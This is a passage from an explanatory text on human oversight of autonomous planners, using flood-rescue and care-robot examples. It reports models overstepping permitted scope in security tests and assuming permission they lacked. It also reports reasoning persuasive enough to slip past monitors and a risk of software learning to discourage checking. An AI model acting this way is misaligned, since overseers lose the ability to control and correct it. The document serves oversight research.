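6. If it may not carry out any of them, it switches to a fail-safe plan and informs its superior, which reconsiders its own options. The problem can climb in this way until it reaches the team leader.

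Suppose the flood team's leader has raised w to 2 because the people on the roofs are getting cold. Plan B now scores 2.5, plan A 1.5 and plan C 1.4. The task manager may only carry out plans with at most a 2.5% chance of an injury, so it rejects plan B, which has a 3% chance. It moves on to plan A, which leaves two people waiting, the outcome the leader raised w to prevent. The node informs its superior only when every plan fails, so the leader may never learn that the limit excluded plan B. A builder can make sure the leader finds out by having the node report every time it rejects its top-ranked plan.

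The person who refuses the medicine from the home-care robot is also the team leader, so the robot has no one higher in the team to refer the refusal to. It is authorised to offer the medicine again every five minutes, but not to force the person to take it. After several refusals, its fail-safe plan is to call in a medical professional from outside the team.

A count of refusals is a crude trigger because it treats every drug alike. With a limit of three, the robot calls a professional ten minutes after the first refusal, whether the person has refused a vitamin tablet or a heart drug. The provider could instead set the limit by how soon a missed dose becomes dangerous, which requires a medical judgement for each drug. The robot could also ask why the person refused, since someone who felt dizzy after yesterday's dose may need a professional straight away.

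### Choosing what a person must review

Builders can add triggers to the value judgement and behaviour generation functions so that the software consults the leader before certain critical actions, even when the node is permitted to carry them out. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that such rules must balance the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of letting the machine act alone.

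The balance can be written as a simple condition. Let q be the chance that the leader would change the choice, G the average improvement when they do, and c the cost of interrupting them. Asking is worthwhile if

q × G > c

If an interruption lowers the score by 0.2 points and the leader would change one choice in ten, the average improvement from a change, G, has to exceed 2 points to justify interrupting. But the value function can't reliably estimate G, because if its weights are wrong, its estimate will be wrong too. Two plans with equal scores may also leave different people on the roofs. It is therefore safer to base some triggers on the kind of harm, so that any plan that leaves a child waiting overnight prompts an interruption, whatever the scores are.

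### What the limits don't catch

The check on authorised power establishes only that a plan is allowed, not that it is the best one available. Suppose the limit on injuries is 3%, so all three flood plans pass, and somebody enters w as 10 instead of 1. The planner then picks plan B, which still passes the check even though it reaches two fewer people within the hour and triples the risk to the crew.

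A service can estimate how much harm a bad ranking could do by replaying past floods and recording the gap between the best and worst plans the node was allowed to carry out. If the gap is large, the service can tighten the limits, though this will lead to more referrals.

Somebody also has to define the limits. For low nodes, engineers can set a maximum speed or a minimum distance. This is harder high in the hierarchy, where someone has to decide whether a plan's consequences are reasonable, because "reasonable" is a legal and social term with no engineering definition. Hunt and colleagues cite an early proposal for an "ethical governor", which could overrule a weapon system's choice of target if the choice broke a rule. That works when people can write down beforehand what would break the rule. For the flood task manager, lawyers, social scientists and engineers would have to agree on a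 figure such as 2.5%, which is as much a value judgement as the 50 points for an injury.

### Whether people can keep up

If a vehicle ranks plans 720 times an hour and each ranking takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all would keep six people fully occupied. Some of the most direct recent evidence on supervising fast machines comes from software agents that write and run code.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks didn't reveal. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In most cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8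 minutes on the others.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied considerably in difficulty.

A larger study had a worse result. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own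 at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work, but users of the real product grant 97% of its approval requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts. People probably read plans more carefully than single commands, though plans may also deserve rejection more often. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they supervised agents during and after the work, and also before it, by setting controls and planning jointly with the agent. A flood leader can likewise do more good by setting w carefully and studying the first plan than by approving every reassignment of a boat.

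Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising automated systems weakens the skills that supervision requires. They suggest watching for approvals that get faster as the work gets harder, and for a falling rate of overrides. A falling rate could mean that the leader has stopped checking or that the planner has improved. Planting known errors in the machine's output shows which, because a leader who has stopped checking will miss them. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

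### A learned check on actions

A cautious rule for control hierarchies allows machine learning in every part of a node except behaviour generation, the function that authorises action. A learned component may propose a plan, but that plan competes with other plans and must stay within the same fixed limits. The person responsible for the team therefore knows that nothing the software has learned can make it exceed those limits.

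Anthropic's study challenges this rule. A classifier, software trained to sort commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The comparison favours the classifier in one respect, because everyone could agree that the planted commands were dangerous. Whether a boat should enter fast water to reach a cold family depends on priorities, and a classifier trained on examples would reproduce the priorities of whoever labelled them. Anthropic also doesn't rely on the classifier alone. Fixed permission rules generally apply first, the classifier should never approve one category of actions, and the software goes back to asking a person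 after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A rescue service could similarly set fixed limits that training can't change, and add a learned check that can block or refer a plan but can't approve one beyond those limits.

### Deciding whether the prediction or the priority is wrong

A leader who disagrees with a ranking may be tempted to change a weight until the right plan comes first. The following procedure helps to avoid changing the wrong thing:

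1. If waiting is dangerous, switch to the approved fallback and continue the procedure afterwards.
2. Write down the preferred plan and what it would lead to, before reading the software's reasons.
3. Have the software score that plan with the current weights. If it beats the winner, the planner never tried it, and the search needs more time or better starting points.
4. Compare the predictions line by line. Correct any that the evidence contradicts, leave the weights alone, and rank the plans again.
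5. If the preferred plan now wins, the prediction was wrong. Tell whoever maintains the world model.
6. If the leader accepts every prediction and still disagrees, the dispute is about priorities. Find the weight at which the preferred plan would win, and change it or refer the change to someone with the authority.
7. If no weight would make it win, look for a missing outcome or a rule of the wrong form.

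Suppose a boat crew reports that the current on plan A's route has strengthened, raising the chance of an injury there from 1% to 5%. Plan A's score falls to 6 − (50 × 0.05) − 2 = 1.5. Plan B's score stays at 2.5, so it now wins, even though the weights haven't changed.

The leader could have produced the same two scores by raising w to 2. The boats would still have set out on plan B, but w would have stayed at 2 after the current slackened. With the risk back at 1%, the planner would still have selected plan B, at three times the risk to the crew, because the leader had changed w instead of the risk estimate.

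The service needs to compare many predictions with what happened, because a single injury doesn't prove that a predicted 1% chance was wrong. If 200 outings each had a predicted 1% chance of an injury, the service should expect about two injuries, and ten would be strong evidence that the predictions are too low.

Researchers can make this comparison more exactly in simulation, by applying the same measure of value to predicted and real outcomes. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, did this for a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They calculated how often the planner's cost would rank a successful result ahead of a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.94 for real outcomes and 0.54 for predicted ones, so the measure of value was sound and the problem lay in the predictions.

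They also scored solutions known to work, as in step 3. In 17 of 20 cases where a planner failed to push a T-shaped block to its target, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the search had missed a plan that the planner would have chosen. This never happened on the robot-arm tasks, where searching longer would mostly have turned up more plans with wrongly favourable predictions.

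Sometimes the measure itself is flawed. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked the same candidates by predicted and by real outcomes. For the T-shaped block, using real outcomes raised one model's correlation with physical success from 0.19 to 0.63. For moving a cube, the ranking was uninformative in all five families of model even with real outcomes, so better predictions alone wouldn't have helped.

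An overall accuracy figure can't replace these tests. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports that total prediction error is only weakly related to a planner's success, while error in the quantities that affect the decision is closely related to it. Suppose the flood software predicts that every plan will reach two more people than it really would. All three scores are 2 points too high, but their order is still right. If the software overestimates only plan A, by 1.2 people, the average error is much smaller, but plan A's true score is 2.3 and plan B should have ranked first.

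### The 2026 incident assessment

The distinction is harder to draw when nobody can read the machine's weights. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its language models entered other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

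In July Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that the real systems were simulated, because their written reasoning kept describing them that way. In September it revised that explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

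To tell the explanations apart, the researchers returned to points in the record, changed the evidence, and reran the model. If a wrong belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed it. With one model, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it give up its original course of action.

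A different model correctly identified its target as real but assumed that it had permission. When the researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it went ahead much less often. The two models behaved similarly, but a supervisor would have had to correct something different in each.

The method has limits. Edited records can lead to unrepresentative behaviour, and a rerun that starts partway through may continue harm the model had already begun. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has given METR, an outside evaluator, access for an independent investigation.

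A reminder of the permitted scope stopped one model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when three steps earlier. A monitoring system that read the same model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning was persuasive, and a supervisor who checks only a machine's explanation could miss similar incidents for the same reason.

### How priorities drift

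Priorities can also change without anyone deciding to change them, for example through retraining. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained language models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. In all five training sequences they tried, the models' direct answers to questions covered in training favoured the larger group more than the data did.

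Removing a preference was harder with some methods than with others. Balanced data worked when the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers, but when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, they often needed data that leaned against the preference. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mix of data restored the balance. The preferences also passed to smaller models trained on the first model's output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions.

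An earlier paper, *Value Drifts* (2025), found that training on preferences barely changed the values a model had already learned from examples. The findings are compatible because *Value Drifts* used two popular public datasets, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the mixture of opinions. A service should repeat its approval tests after every retraining and keep the previous version of the model, since more training may not undo what the retraining changed.

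Software that learns from overrides can also drift. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot away because she wants it to keep its distance. The robot's objective has no term for distance from people, so when it detects that its distance from the table has changed, it learns to move closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that methods that keep a range of possible objectives have the same weakness, because they assume that the right one is in the range.

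The flood planner could make this mistake if a leader kept choosing plan B because one of the people waiting depended on an oxygen machine. The software has no entry for medical need, so it would estimate w at above 1.5 and apply that estimate to everybody. The 2018 paper's remedy is for the robot to learn less from corrections that seem less relevant to the things it represents.

Overrides may also be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. After a run of overrides, a service should therefore ask the leader what is wrong, and not let the software adjust the weights by itself.

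An adaptive interface can shift priorities without changing any weights. If a leader accepts ten plans without opening the list of people left waiting, the interface may learn to move that list to a second screen, where the leader won't see it on the eleventh night. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop in training. A tired supervisor approves whatever is easy to skim, the developers count approvals as success, and the software learns to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. A service can avoid the loop by keeping unexamined approvals out of the training data.

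### What a change record should hold

To tell drift from a decision, a service needs a record of every deliberate change. This example concerns an invented change to w:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Old and new weight | w rises from 1 to 1.6 |
| Reason | Residents consulted after the spring flood wanted fewer long waits |
| Approver | Operations director, after consulting the crews |
| Decisions that would have differed | 9 of 212 past rankings |
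| Effect on those 9 | 14 fewer long waits, 11 fewer people reached within the hour, 0.2 more expected injuries |
| Review date | End of the flood season |

The rows on past decisions and their effects matter more to most readers than the weights do. A director can't tell from "1 to 1.6" alone whether the change is large, but can judge whether 14 fewer long waits are worth 11 fewer early rescues and slightly greater danger to the crews. Readers can also use the figures to check the arithmetic. Under the old weights, the nine changes total 14 − 11 − (50 × 0.2) = −7 points. Under the new ones, they total (1.6 × 14) − 11 − 10 = 1.4 points. If the new weights didn't favour the new plans, there would be an error in the replay.

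The replay depends on the old predictions, so it can't show what would have happened later in each flood if the boats had gone elsewhere. It also covers only floods like those in the records.

The service should make the same kind of entry for a retrained model, a new camera threshold, a change to authorised power or a redesigned screen, because each can change who gets help even if no weight changes. In an emergency, the leader may have to change w first and write down the reason later. That change should expire at the end of the shift so the next leader doesn't inherit it unknowingly.
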